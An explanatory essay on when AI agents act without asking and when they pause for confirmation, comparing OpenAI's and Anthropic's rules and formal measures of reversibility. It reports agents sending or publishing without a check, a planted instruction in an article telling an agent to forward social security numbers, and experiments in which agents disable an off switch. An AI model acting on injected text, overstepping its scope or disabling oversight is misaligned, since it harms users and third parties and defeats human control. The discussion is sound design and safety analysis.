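# Routine and consequential actions by AI agents: reversibility, commitments and effects on third parties

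## Why is sending an email treated differently from editing a file?

An AI agent is an AI model that can act through software tools as well as write text. A chatbot can only answer a question about a business trip, whereas an agent can search for flights, fill in the airline's form and buy the ticket. Agents also edit documents, manage calendars, write code and send messages, and anyone who uses one has to decide how much it may do without asking. An agent usually edits files on its user's computer without stopping, but developers and users expect it to check before it sends an email, pays for something or posts in public. Actions that an agent may take without checking first are called routine, and those that need a check first, by a person or an automated reviewer, are called consequential.

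Most people would agree on where the line falls in those examples, but they might well disagree about why. It could be because nobody can unsend an email, because a payment commits the person whose money it is, or because a public post affects people who had no say in it. These reasons mostly put the line in the same place for emails, payments and public posts, but not for many other things agents do.

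### How text becomes action

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI that decides for itself how to achieve what the user wants instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which Anthropic's technical documentation page *How tool use works* explains. The model never runs anything itself, so without tools it can only describe sending an email. A developer writes an application that sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. When the model needs a tool, it writes a short structured block giving the tool's name (say, "send email") and the inputs (the recipient, subject line and body).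 Software outside the model reads the block, carries out the operation and returns the result as text, after which the model may make another call.

A model's output for editing a file looks much like its output for sending an email, since each is a few lines of text that name a tool. Any difference in how consequential the two actions are comes from what the software does next and whom that affects.

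An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo than a chatbot's. With a chatbot, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, a user who notices an error can discard the output, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent's error can leave a deleted record or a completed payment, and the agent's later steps may build on the mistake. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, warns in its definition of a tool that some calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

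The model requests an action and the application carries it out, so the application can hold the request, show it to someone, and run it only if that person approves. OpenAI's integration guide for developers who let models operate a browser or desktop tells them to build this check into the application. Instructions to the model help, but the model's request does not count as the user's permission.

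### Whose permission, and for what

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A third party is anyone else the action affects. Third parties who knowingly deal with the principal, as a seller does, are called counterparties. Others learn of the action afterwards or never hear of it.

A confirmation is a pause just before a specific action so that the principal can approve or stop it. Pre-approval is permission the principal gives in the original request, such as "send it to everyone on the list as soon as it's ready", so the agent doesn't need to ask again. The principal and agent can also agree on a wider scope of autonomy, the limits within which the agent may act without asking. These typically include a budget and a deadline.

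The distinction between routine and consequential actions concerns permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios for testing when models check with the user, separates asking for permission from asking for a missing fact. An agent that asks "Which of the two files do you mean?" needs information, but one that asks "May I permanently delete this file?" can know every relevant fact and still lack permission.

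Pre-approval does not always satisfy the person who gave it, either. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students raised the missing check as a concern. One admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review because there might have been context to add or leave out. The student had approved sending the email before there was any wording to review.

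### A team dinner, step by step

Suppose a manager asks an agent to arrange a dinner for her team. The agent adds two recent hires and a column for allergies to the guest list, a spreadsheet on her laptop. It drafts an invitation and saves it, then sends it to the team. It pays a restaurant a deposit to hold the table, then posts the event on the team's public page.

The manager is the principal. Her colleagues, the restaurant and anyone who reads the page are third parties. The restaurant is also a counterparty because it knowingly takes her booking.

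An agent that follows current guidance would edit the list and write the draft without stopping, then pause before each of sending, paying and posting. OpenAI lists all three as actions to confirm immediately beforehand, while pre-approval can be enough for moving or renaming files. The same guide tells developers to let the agent finish the safe work and pause only at the point of risk, so the agent would not interrupt the manager until the invitation was ready to send. In a similar example from Anthropic, users can set permissions in its products so that Claude may always read the calendar but needs approval before sending anyone an invitation.

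OpenAI's guide also calls for confirmation of some actions that stay on the manager's laptop. If she had asked the agent to delete last year's guest list, it would need to confirm with her first, even though the file is hers and nobody else would notice.

Developers recommend these pauses and many users want them, but agents don't always pause. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), agents typically ran a task from start to finish and left the user to inspect only the final result. OpenClaw did the same with the students' emails in 2026. Even saving a file without asking can bother people a little. In the student study, the agent made a two-day schedule and saved it as a file unprompted, and 8 of the 20 students expressed surprise. Their wish for the agent to ask first was still low on that task, at 2.55 on a five-point scale. One student complained that the agent had not mentioned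 the file, which a line in its closing message would have resolved.

### Three candidate explanations

The first candidate is irreversibility. A consequential action is one that the agent or its principal cannot undo afterwards, so the check has to come before it. Once the invitation is in the team's inboxes, the agent can send a correction, but it cannot restore the state in which nobody had read it. (What counts as undoing takes some care to define.)

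Another possibility is that the action binds the principal, meaning that it gives them a new obligation or ends one of their rights. When the agent pays the deposit, it spends the manager's money and accepts the restaurant's terms in her name. On this view, the manager should decide whether to make that commitment.

Or the explanation may be third-party reach, which is how much an action affects people who did not agree to it. The manager chose to use an agent, but her colleagues did not agree to receive its messages or to have their whereabouts on Thursday evening made public.

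Set against the dinner, the three properties line up like this:

| Step | Can anyone undo it? | Does it bind the manager? | Does it reach people who did not agree? | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the guest list | Yes, by restoring the earlier version | No | No | Goes ahead |
| Draft the invitation | Yes, by deleting the draft | No | No | Goes ahead |
| Send the invitation | No, though a correction can follow | Somewhat: colleagues now expect a dinner | Yes, the colleagues | Pauses |
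| Pay the deposit | Only if the restaurant refunds it | Yes | Hardly: the restaurant chose to take bookings | Pauses |
| Post the event | In part: the post can come down, but readers may have copied it | Somewhat: she has announced a plan | Yes, readers and anyone the post names | Pauses |

The stock examples are nearly useless for choosing between the explanations, because the steps an agent takes without pausing have none of the properties and every step it pauses before has at least two. Someone who thinks only irreversibility matters can account for the whole table by stressing that the refund is uncertain and that copies of the post may survive. Someone who thinks only binding acts matter can do the same if an invitation and an announcement count as small promises. The deposit is the hardest case for third-party reach, though a defender could reply that the restaurant will now turn other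 diners away. Each explanation requires stretching a definition somewhere, and adding more emails and deposits would not help, because the properties would still occur together.

The same difficulty affects the best direct evidence about what users want. After each task, Pochampally and colleagues asked their students how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 out of 5 for the email, 2.85 for finding a deadline in a folder of files, and between 2.40 and 2.55 for the other three tasks. The researchers attribute the gap to the email being both irreversible and visible to outsiders, but concede that their design cannot separate the two. To do so, they would need tasks that vary reversibility and visibility independently while the stakes stay fixed. The study hardly covers binding acts, because the email was a request for clarification, which commits a student to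 very little.

The study suggests that people don't always want a check when a lot is at stake. Of the five tasks, picking the right version of an assignment to hand in had the highest stakes, but participants' wish for approval was lowest there. However, the agent only identified the file, and the student still had to submit it, so the comparison is between advice and action as much as between high and moderate stakes.

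Writers on agents also often group these properties together. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, classes deletion, financial transfer and public broadcast together as high-stakes and irreversible actions. In one case, the user asks for a summary of an internal wildlife survey and then for a press release to every journalist and subscriber on an outside mailing list. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, published without pausing. *AgentAbstain* faults it because the audience had grown from colleagues to the public and because the step was irreversible, though either reason might have been enough alone.

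*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a more formal example, treating agents' actions as risks to price, roughly as an insurer would. Under its definition, an action bears side effects if it changes some designated part of the outside world, such as a financial ledger, a message to a third party or a legal commitment, and the agent alone cannot reverse the change freely and at once, within agreed limits of time and cost. That may be a sensible boundary for pricing, but it doesn't explain whether a message matters because someone receives it or because nobody can take it back.

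Separating the effects of these properties requires cases in which only one of them changes. Pochampally builds such a pair from a request to clean up a downloads folder. In one version the agent moves a generated thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the other it deletes the thumbnail permanently. In both, the user makes the same request, no outsider is involved and nobody takes on an obligation, so if the agent should act differently, reversibility must be the reason. Such a pair can show that reversibility matters, but it can't show that other properties don't. Pairs that change only one property are also hard to write. Of the 24 that Pochampally designed to vary either the stakes or the reversibility, review found that 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed at all.

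### What the wrong rule would cost

In the dinner example, it makes little practical difference which explanation is right, because an agent following any of them would pause at about the same points. The choice matters when someone writes a general rule and an agent applies it to actions that nobody had in mind.

Suppose an agent has to check with the manager only before irreversible actions. It would ask before permanently deleting a thumbnail, but it might copy the allergy column from the guest list onto the team's public page without asking, because it can take the page down again. If effects on third parties are what matter, the rule gets both cases wrong. A rule that requires a check only before binding acts would make the agent ask before reserving a table that the manager could cancel for free, but would let it erase the only copy of her budget. A rule that considers only effects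 on people who have not agreed would make the agent ask before sending every one-line note to a colleague, but would let it sign the manager up for a year's subscription without asking, because the seller is willing.

Pochampally separately counts the times an agent acts where people would have wanted a check and the times it holds back where they would have let it proceed. These errors are related in practice. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything automatically, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. If so, a manager who has already approved thirty thumbnails is less likely to read the thirty-first request, which may be the one about the allergies.

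## Where do developers' published rules put the line?

Developers have to write general rules of this kind, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs in some detail. Each company's rules appear in a general document on how its models should behave, in guides for people who build applications with those models, and in the settings of its own products. The general documents explain the companies' reasoning but classify few particular actions. The guides classify many, usually without giving a reason, so readers have to infer from the pattern which property of an action, such as its reversibility, explains its classification.

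### The principles in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI gives every rule in its Model Spec a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override a root-level rule. A user-level rule is a default that users or developers can explicitly override. They can also override a guideline implicitly. For example, a request to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. In the October 2025 edition, two root-level sections dealt with agents' actions.

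One of OpenAI's published rules covers the scope of an agent's autonomy. OpenAI accepts that confirming every step of a complicated task would often be impractical, so the agent and the user must share an understanding of which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money or access to data it may use, and when it must stop and ask. A product's design can settle this in advance. For example, an agent may edit code directly if the programmer has switched on an option to apply changes automatically.

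For other tasks, the agent can propose the limits itself. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the agent says it assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether to go ahead if it can find an itinerary that fits. A yes would cover the flights, the hotel and the transfers.

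The agent must then stay within the limits, even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI recommends keeping the limits in a structured record, with fields for the permitted tools, deadline and maximum cost, so that software can enforce them. Every scope has a timer, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. The same limits apply to any agents it delegates work to. Some activities, including hacking, deception and acquiring resources, are forbidden unless the agent's instructions explicitly authorise them.

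In the other section, OpenAI tells the agent to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. A side effect is usually a change beyond what the task required, but OpenAI also counts changes the user requested, such as the purchase of the ticket. Its examples are spending money, sending emails, deleting files on the user's computer, modifying documents elsewhere, passing sensitive data to a tool, expanding permissions and delegating to another agent. It also includes generating text, because this uses the user's time and money.

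No single property covers all of these actions, and expanding an agent's permissions may have none of the three. The user could withdraw the permission a minute later without anyone else noticing. The expansion matters because of what the agent, or someone who had taken control of it, could do in the meantime.

Most of the section's practical advice is about reversibility. The agent should back up data before an irreversible step, try a dry run where it can, and record how to reverse what it did. OpenAI also prefers changes the agent can undo itself to ones the user would have to undo. It mentions other people only briefly, when it tells the agent to favour approaches that cause little disruption to the user and to non-users. It gives even less attention to commitments, and apart from spending, none of its examples is a promise or a contract.

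Elsewhere, the Spec sets a firmer rule about contacting other people. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the agent may suggest how to handle it but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. OpenAI explains that the agent would then be pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and doesn't mention the colleague's interests.

#### Why an explicit request may not be enough

OpenAI says the side-effects section is meant to avoid bad surprises, meaning lasting harm that the user may not have intended to allow. So it matters both how much damage would remain after a mistake and how likely the agent is to have misread the request. When the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI tells the agent to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

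In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the user wanted the files tidied, and that recreating them would take 20 hours. Deleting them would then waste an average of two hours of the user's time. Moving them to an archive folder, which the user could reverse in a minute, would waste an average of six seconds. If the user had named each file and asked for its deletion, a misunderstanding would be much less likely, so the average time wasted by deleting them would be much smaller.

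The same reasoning applies when a user tells the agent to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the agent simply does so. The agent should first offer to show the user the list of newsletters and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. The instruction was explicit, but it left the agent to judge which newsletters go unread and which emails are promotional. Archiving also makes permission less important, because the user can recover any email the agent misjudged.

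#### The October 2026 edition

OpenAI has since revised the Spec, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

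The section on side effects is now one of those defaults. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text broadly similar to the old, but noted that OpenAI had moved this section from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus thought it made no functional difference. This is plausible, since users could already authorise a side effect by including it in the agreed scope. A related rule, still at root level, says that the agent must treat side effects as real, even if it suspects that it is in a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

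By making the whole section a default, which users can waive, OpenAI treats control of side effects mainly as a service to the principal. It makes sense for users to be able to waive a rule that protects their own files and money, but they have no obvious right to waive one that protects the people who receive their emails. Protection for third parties then has to come from the remaining root-level rules, which, according to Mowshowitz, now put more emphasis on preventing illegality and the exposure of private information.

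The new edition also covers actions that users may later regret, such as sending an angry email. The agent can raise that possibility beforehand, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

### OpenAI's list for agents that use a computer

OpenAI's *Computer use*, the guide for developers of browser and desktop agents, is much more specific than the Spec and has three levels of confirmation.

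| Level | Actions |
|---|---|
| Hand over to the user | The last step of changing a password; bypassing a safety barrier in a browser or on a website, such as a security warning or a paywall |
| Always confirm immediately beforehand | Deleting local or cloud data; changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting forms of access; solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots); installing or running newly downloaded software; sending, posting, submitting or otherwise representing the user to a third party; subscribing to or unsubscribing from notifications; confirming financial transactions; changing system settings such as a VPN (an encrypted connection) or the computer's password; medical-care actions |
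| Pre-approval can be enough | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; accepting a browser's permission prompts; passing age verification; accepting "are you sure?" warnings; uploading files; moving or renaming files; entering code the model wrote into tools or the operating system; transmitting sensitive data, if the user approved that specific use |

The agent must also confirm any action at the pre-approval level that the original request doesn't clearly cover. Each confirmation should explain the risk and how the agent will carry out the change. The agent may group several well-defined actions into one confirmation if it is about to take them all, but it may not include later steps that are still unclear.

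In the London booking example, the user approved a budget before the agent had found any flights or hotels. *Computer use* would require the agent to ask again before paying, though it could ask about several bookings at once. The Spec lets a user authorize up to $4,000 in spending in advance, whereas the guide leaves the final decision on each payment to the user.

#### Deleting, unsubscribing and uploading

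The entries for payments and posts easily fit the three properties. It is less clear why deleting data and unsubscribing should always need confirmation when a user can approve an upload in advance.

Reversibility seems to be the reason for the rule on deletion. But OpenAI doesn't distinguish between files the user can recover and files they can't, which was the only difference between Pochampally's two versions of the thumbnail task. A rule based strictly on reversibility would let the agent move the thumbnail to the Trash. The blanket rule is easier to follow, since the agent doesn't have to find out whether there is a backup, but the agent will ask some unnecessary questions.

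In the Spec's email example, OpenAI groups unsubscribing with deletion as something that could be hard to undo after a mistake. This is partly true, because a user can subscribe again only after noticing which newsletters have stopped coming, and may never see the issues in between. But the loss is usually small, which makes unsubscribing a weaker example. A paid subscription would raise the question of commitments much more clearly than a free newsletter does.

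Uploading a file can do far more damage, because someone can copy the file within seconds and it may contain information about people who never agreed to its release. Uploading would therefore belong with sending, whether actions are grouped by reversibility or by their effects on third parties.

A likely reason for the difference is how much the user knows when giving permission. A user who asks an agent to upload a signed lease to the landlord's website has chosen the file and the destination, but one who asks it to email the landlord about the lease hasn't seen the email. OpenAI's condition for sensitive data fits this explanation, because pre-approval counts only if the user approved the specific data and its use. The rule on deletion doesn't fit, because the agent must ask again even when the user has named the file to delete.

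The guide is also inconsistent about sending. In its main list, sending and posting always need confirmation. But one of the passages OpenAI offers developers to adapt for their agents' instructions allows an agent to post, send or upload data without a further check if the user gave narrow, specific consent at the start. A developer who copied only that passage would end up with a more permissive agent than one who copied the list.

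#### Entries about security

Several other entries make more sense as security measures. For example, the agent must always ask before changing a VPN setting, even though a user can turn the VPN back on in seconds and the change neither creates an obligation nor affects anyone else. The reason is presumably that the computer is less well protected while the VPN is off.

In another example, newly downloaded software always needs confirmation, but the user can pre-approve code that the model wrote, even if both programs would have the same effects. The rules differ because a stranger may have tampered with the download. The Spec gives a similar example about instructions, in which a user pastes in an article on productivity without noticing that its last line tells the agent to search their email for social security numbers and forward what it finds. The agent should help with the article and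 ask about the last line, because the user may not have written or even read it.

CAPTCHAs and paywalls are barriers set up by third parties. A website's owner uses a CAPTCHA to admit people and exclude software, so an agent that solves one arguably acts against the owner's wishes. That effect on a third party is a reason for caution, but it is not clear why the user's confirmation should help, since the user can't consent on the owner's behalf. OpenAI goes further with paywalls and makes the user take over, so a person at least decides whether to go around the barrier.

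Age verification is hard to reconcile with the rest of the list. An agent that passes an age check tells a website something about the user, and the list otherwise always requires confirmation before an agent represents the user to a third party. OpenAI gives no reason for the exception.

"Are you sure?" warnings look just as odd at first, since websites often show them before an irreversible action. The explanation may be that the action itself has its own entry. If the warning is about deleting an account, the agent should already have confirmed the deletion with the user, so asking again would add little.

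### Who gets to set the rules

OpenAI built its early confirmation rules into the model's training. In January 2025 it published a system card (a safety report on a new model or product) for Operator, an agent that used a web browser. OpenAI sorted the tasks users might set, and the actions those tasks involved, by how much they could harm the user or others and how easy a bad outcome would be to reverse. If a user asked Operator to buy a pair of shoes, for example, searching for shoes and opening the checkout page would do no harm, but completing the purchase could leave the user with the wrong pair.

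Operator's two criteria cover reversibility directly and include effects on third parties as one kind of harm, but they don't treat binding acts separately. In the example of buying the wrong shoes, the problem is that the mistake inconveniences and frustrates the user. The example doesn't consider that the agent has entered into a sale in the user's name. Under these criteria, a binding act that was easy to cancel and did little harm would therefore rank low.

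The GPT-5.4 system card describes OpenAI's move from a single confirmation policy trained into the model to one supplied with the model's instructions. An application's developer can write that policy. For example, a company whose agent works on disposable test machines could let it delete files freely, while a clinic might require confirmation before the agent changes any record.

*Computer use* fits this newer approach. OpenAI tells developers to treat the confirmation policy as part of designing their product, and its three levels are guidance for them to adapt. It also suggests that developers who already have their own software for running agents compare setups partly by how well the agent keeps to the policy. (How well models do this in tests is a separate matter.)

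Users are getting some of the same control. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that have their own computers and can keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Two people with the same agent may therefore draw the line in different places.

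OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a surprisingly cautious example. A dot notices that the price of a television its user recently bought has fallen by $300. It checks the shop's price-match policy on its own but waits for approval before starting a refund request. None of the three properties gives a strong reason to wait. The user could probably withdraw the request, it creates no obviously new obligation, and the shop invites such requests by having the policy. The more natural reason is that the dot would be speaking to the shop in the user's name. *Computer use* has similar wording about "representing the user to a third party", which covers even messages that promise nothing.

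In the same announcement, OpenAI mentions a dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. OpenAI doesn't mention approval in this example, although the volunteers would have more reason to care than the shop. The omission may mean little in a short product announcement, but it shows that a list of examples can easily leave readers unsure about cases it doesn't cover. Anyone who writes their own confirmation policy faces the same problem with actions that OpenAI hasn't listed.

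### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic relies more on general considerations that its models can apply to new cases. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's main document on how its models should think and behave. Under the constitution, Claude should consider how severe and reversible a possible harm would be and how many people it would affect.

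The constitution also has advice for long tasks that Claude carries out mostly alone. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to see and reverse. But Anthropic thinks a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. On a narrow reading, "destructive" would cover deleting a database but not sending an ordinary email, which destroys nothing.

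The prompting guide in Anthropic's documentation has sample wording for developers who want Claude to check before risky actions. The wording encourages Claude to take local, reversible actions, such as editing files and running tests, but to ask before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to others. Examples of visible actions include sending messages, commenting on other people's code and pushing code (uploading it to a team's shared copy).

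This guidance comes closer than OpenAI's list to naming the properties that make an action need a check, and any one of them is enough. But being "visible to others" is not quite the same as affecting third parties. Programmers who join a shared project have agreed to see one another's changes, and an action can harm a stranger who never sees it. The guidance does not mention binding commitments, perhaps because its examples come from programming, where agents rarely have to accept a seller's terms.

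Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Edits inside the project folder skip this review because, according to Anthropic, programmers can inspect them through version control, software that keeps earlier states of a project. But version control can only restore work that someone has saved to it. If an agent overwrites an afternoon's changes that the programmer hasn't yet saved there, it may destroy them, even though the file is local and belongs to the project.

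The reviewer's default rules for blocking actions cover four groups: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, going beyond what the user has trusted the agent with, and bypassing other people's review or otherwise affecting them. The groups on security and trust resemble OpenAI's entries on VPNs, permissions and downloaded software. Both companies therefore restrict actions that may do no damage by themselves but make later damage more likely.

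### Twelve actions compared

The answers below apply in ordinary circumstances. A backup or a generous refund policy could change several of them. The last two actions come from Anthropic's rules and the others from *Computer use*.

| Action | Rule | Hard to undo? | Binds the principal? | Reaches people who did not agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish changing a password | Hand over | No | No | No |
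| Bypass a paywall | Hand over | No | No | Yes, the publisher |
| Delete a file | Always confirm | Yes, without a backup | No | No |
| Send an email | Always confirm | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Pay for an order | Always confirm | Depends on the seller | Yes | No, the seller agreed |
| Unsubscribe from a free newsletter | Always confirm | Slightly | No | No |
| Solve a CAPTCHA | Always confirm | No | No | Yes, the site's owner |
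| Turn off a VPN | Always confirm | No | No | No |
| Upload a file | Pre-approval can be enough | Yes, once someone copies it | No | Sometimes, if it concerns other people |
| Rename a file | Pre-approval can be enough | No | No | No |
| Edit a file in a coding project | Goes ahead | No, with version control | No | No |
| Push code to a shared project | Ask first | In part | No | In part, the other programmers |

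Irreversibility explains the rule on deletion, and effects on third parties explain the rule on CAPTCHAs, but neither explains both. The clearest reason to confirm a payment is that it commits the principal, but that reason explains almost none of the other rules in the table.

Requiring a check whenever an action has any of the three properties would work better, but it would still get some entries wrong. Changing a password has none of them, yet OpenAI restricts it more tightly than sending an email, which can have all three. The password and the VPN matter because they protect everything else on the account or computer. The rule would also require a check for some file uploads that don't need one. An upload can be irreversible and harm other people, but it needs no further check if the user has clearly approved it. To account for this, a rule would have to consider how much the user knew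 when giving permission as well as what the upload could do.

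## What does it mean for an agent's action to be reversible?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell agents to take more care over actions that are hard to undo, but it isn't always obvious whether an agent has undone an action. Suppose the manager's agent copies the allergy column from her guest list onto the team's public page, then takes it down an hour later. The page is now exactly as it was, but anyone who read it during that hour still knows which of her colleagues can't eat nuts, so the agent has only partly undone what it did.

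Calling an action reversible conveys little unless one also specifies what can be restored, who can restore it, how much money or effort that would take and how long it remains possible. For example, an employee may be unable to recover a deleted file that the company's IT department could restore from a backup within the week.

### Getting back to an earlier state

The simplest definition comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions in advance. *POLAR* (2026), which presents a method for screening agents' tool calls, explains that planners call an action reversible if further actions can restore the state before it. Later work in planning replaced this yes-or-no test with degrees of reversibility.

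Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, also wanted a matter of degree. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a way to discourage needless damage without listing every kind of damage beforehand. They start from the reachability of a state y from a state x. If the agent can get from x to y in N steps at best, then

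R(x; y) = γ^N

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. (If chance is involved, R is the highest expected value that any way of behaving can achieve.) With γ at 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, a state 69 steps away has about 0.5, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If γ is exactly 1, the number of steps stops mattering and R is just the chance of ever getting there. The choice of γ therefore settles whether a slow, laborious reversal counts as a full one.

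An obvious penalty for an action would be 1 − R, measured from the new state back to the old one. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent can't get back, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, considers every state the agent might have wanted to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here, s is the state after the action, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and the sum runs over all n possible states x. The result is the average amount of reachability the agent has lost. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

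In one of their test environments, an agent has to move a box out of its way to reach a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right. Even the push to the right isn't perfectly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back. Suppose the room has ten possible arrangements of agent and box, all reachable from the start, and γ is 1. If the push to the right rules out only the original arrangement, relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/10, or 0.1. If the push into the corner rules out eight arrangements, the penalty is 0.8. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to take the longer route. In experiments averaged over 20 training runs, agents with the simpler penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents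 with relative reachability almost always chose the safe route.

The agent subtracts the penalty from its reward for the task, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking a vase while crossing a room with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the agent can walk around the vase, whereas every omelette needs broken eggs. An email the user has asked for is like the eggs, because the agent can't send it without informing the recipient.

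#### Counting what the agent gains

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a broader measure in 2019, attainable utility, which Krakovna and colleagues tested alongside their own. It considers how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, instead of which states it could reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/m) Σ |V(s′; g) − V(s; g)|

V(s; g) is the most the agent could achieve on goal g starting from s, and the sum is over m goals. In the box environment this gives a similar result, because once a box is stuck in a corner, the agent can no longer achieve any goal that requires the box to be elsewhere. But attainable utility counts gains as well as losses.

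Relative reachability and attainable utility can give different penalties when an agent expands its own permissions. If an agent gives itself access to the payroll system, no state becomes harder to reach, so the relative reachability penalty is zero. If the access lets it fully achieve two of ten goals, neither of which it could pursue at all before, the attainable utility penalty is 0.2.

In another of the experiments, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had done nothing, both measures let it disable the switch if they counted only losses, but not if they also counted gains. However, an agent that avoids every large change in what it can do may also avoid improvements that people want.

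### Whose changes should survive?

Krakovna and colleagues found that the choice of baseline could matter as much as the formula. The natural baseline is the state in which the agent started, but other people keep acting while the agent works. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored. Agents trained to keep earlier states reachable, with the starting state as the baseline, took the sushi off the belt.

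Comparing with a world in which the agent never did anything solves that problem but can create another. Some agents earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then put it back to break, because it would have broken if they had done nothing. The baseline that avoided both problems was the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Undo features in ordinary software can fail in the same way as the sushi agent. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, let another writer change a separate paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four variants of the test, this returned the file to its exact starting contents and erased the other writer's work. A method that removed only the agent's edit kept the other writer's change. When both edits touched the same line, it changed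 nothing and left the conflict for someone to resolve.

The results were worse with Git, a version control system in which programmers save changes as commits. After the agent made a commit and a colleague added another, the documented undo command removed the latest commit, which was the colleague's, and left the agent's in place. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that someone had since added. Once other people have built on an agent's change, the goal should be to restore the state they would be in now if the agent hadn't made it, which a backup can't do.

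### Learning what can't be undone

Relative reachability is practical only in small simulated worlds. Krakovna and colleagues calculated how reachable every state was from every other, and used a simulator to find what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A world with a million states has a trillion pairs of states, and a laptop with an internet connection has far more than a million states.

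An agent can instead learn to estimate whether it could get back. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second set of behaviours, a reset policy, to return the agent to its usual starting conditions. The agent avoids actions after which a successful return looks too unlikely. This method needs no list of states, but like the simpler reachability penalty, it compares everything with the start and can't tell a small permanent loss from a large one.

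Whether an agent can reverse an action also depends on whether it can practice undoing it. A robot can knock over a block many times while it learns to stand it up again, but an office agent can't learn which emails to avoid by sending them and trying to get them back. Developers of language-model agents have mostly used methods from databases instead, either recording enough information to undo an action or writing the undo step in advance.

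### Rolling back and compensating

A database groups changes into transactions. Until a transaction commits, meaning that its changes take effect, the database can roll it back, leaving the data as if the transaction had never run. But a long transaction ties up data that other users need. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed dividing it into shorter transactions that commit one at a time, so that other users' work can run in between. If the sequence fails partway, the database runs compensating transactions to amend what the committed steps did, because it can no longer roll those steps back.

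Rolling back removes a change before it has affected anything else, whereas compensating adds a new change to make up for one that already has. If the manager's agent puts the wrong date in the invitation and fixes the draft, nobody else sees the mistake. If it has already sent the invitation, it can send a correction, but this compensates for the mistake without reversing it, because her colleagues have still received two emails and one of them may have hired a babysitter for the wrong night.

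Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *GoEX*, a system for running agents' actions. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check proposed code, so an agent could act first and let the user keep or undo what it did. For databases, the user can choose between two ways of undoing. One holds the transaction open until the user decides, which guarantees a clean rollback but may keep other people waiting. The other commits the change at once and has the model write a command to undo it. The system can test this command on a small mock database first, but that doesn't guarantee a clean rollback.

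Writing the right undo command can be harder than it looks. Undoing a sent message in the chat service Slack means deleting it, but the software also needs to know how many messages to delete. GoEX records whether each undo worked, so that the model should get a given kind of undo wrong only once. Even one failure would matter more for a company's payroll than for a chat message.

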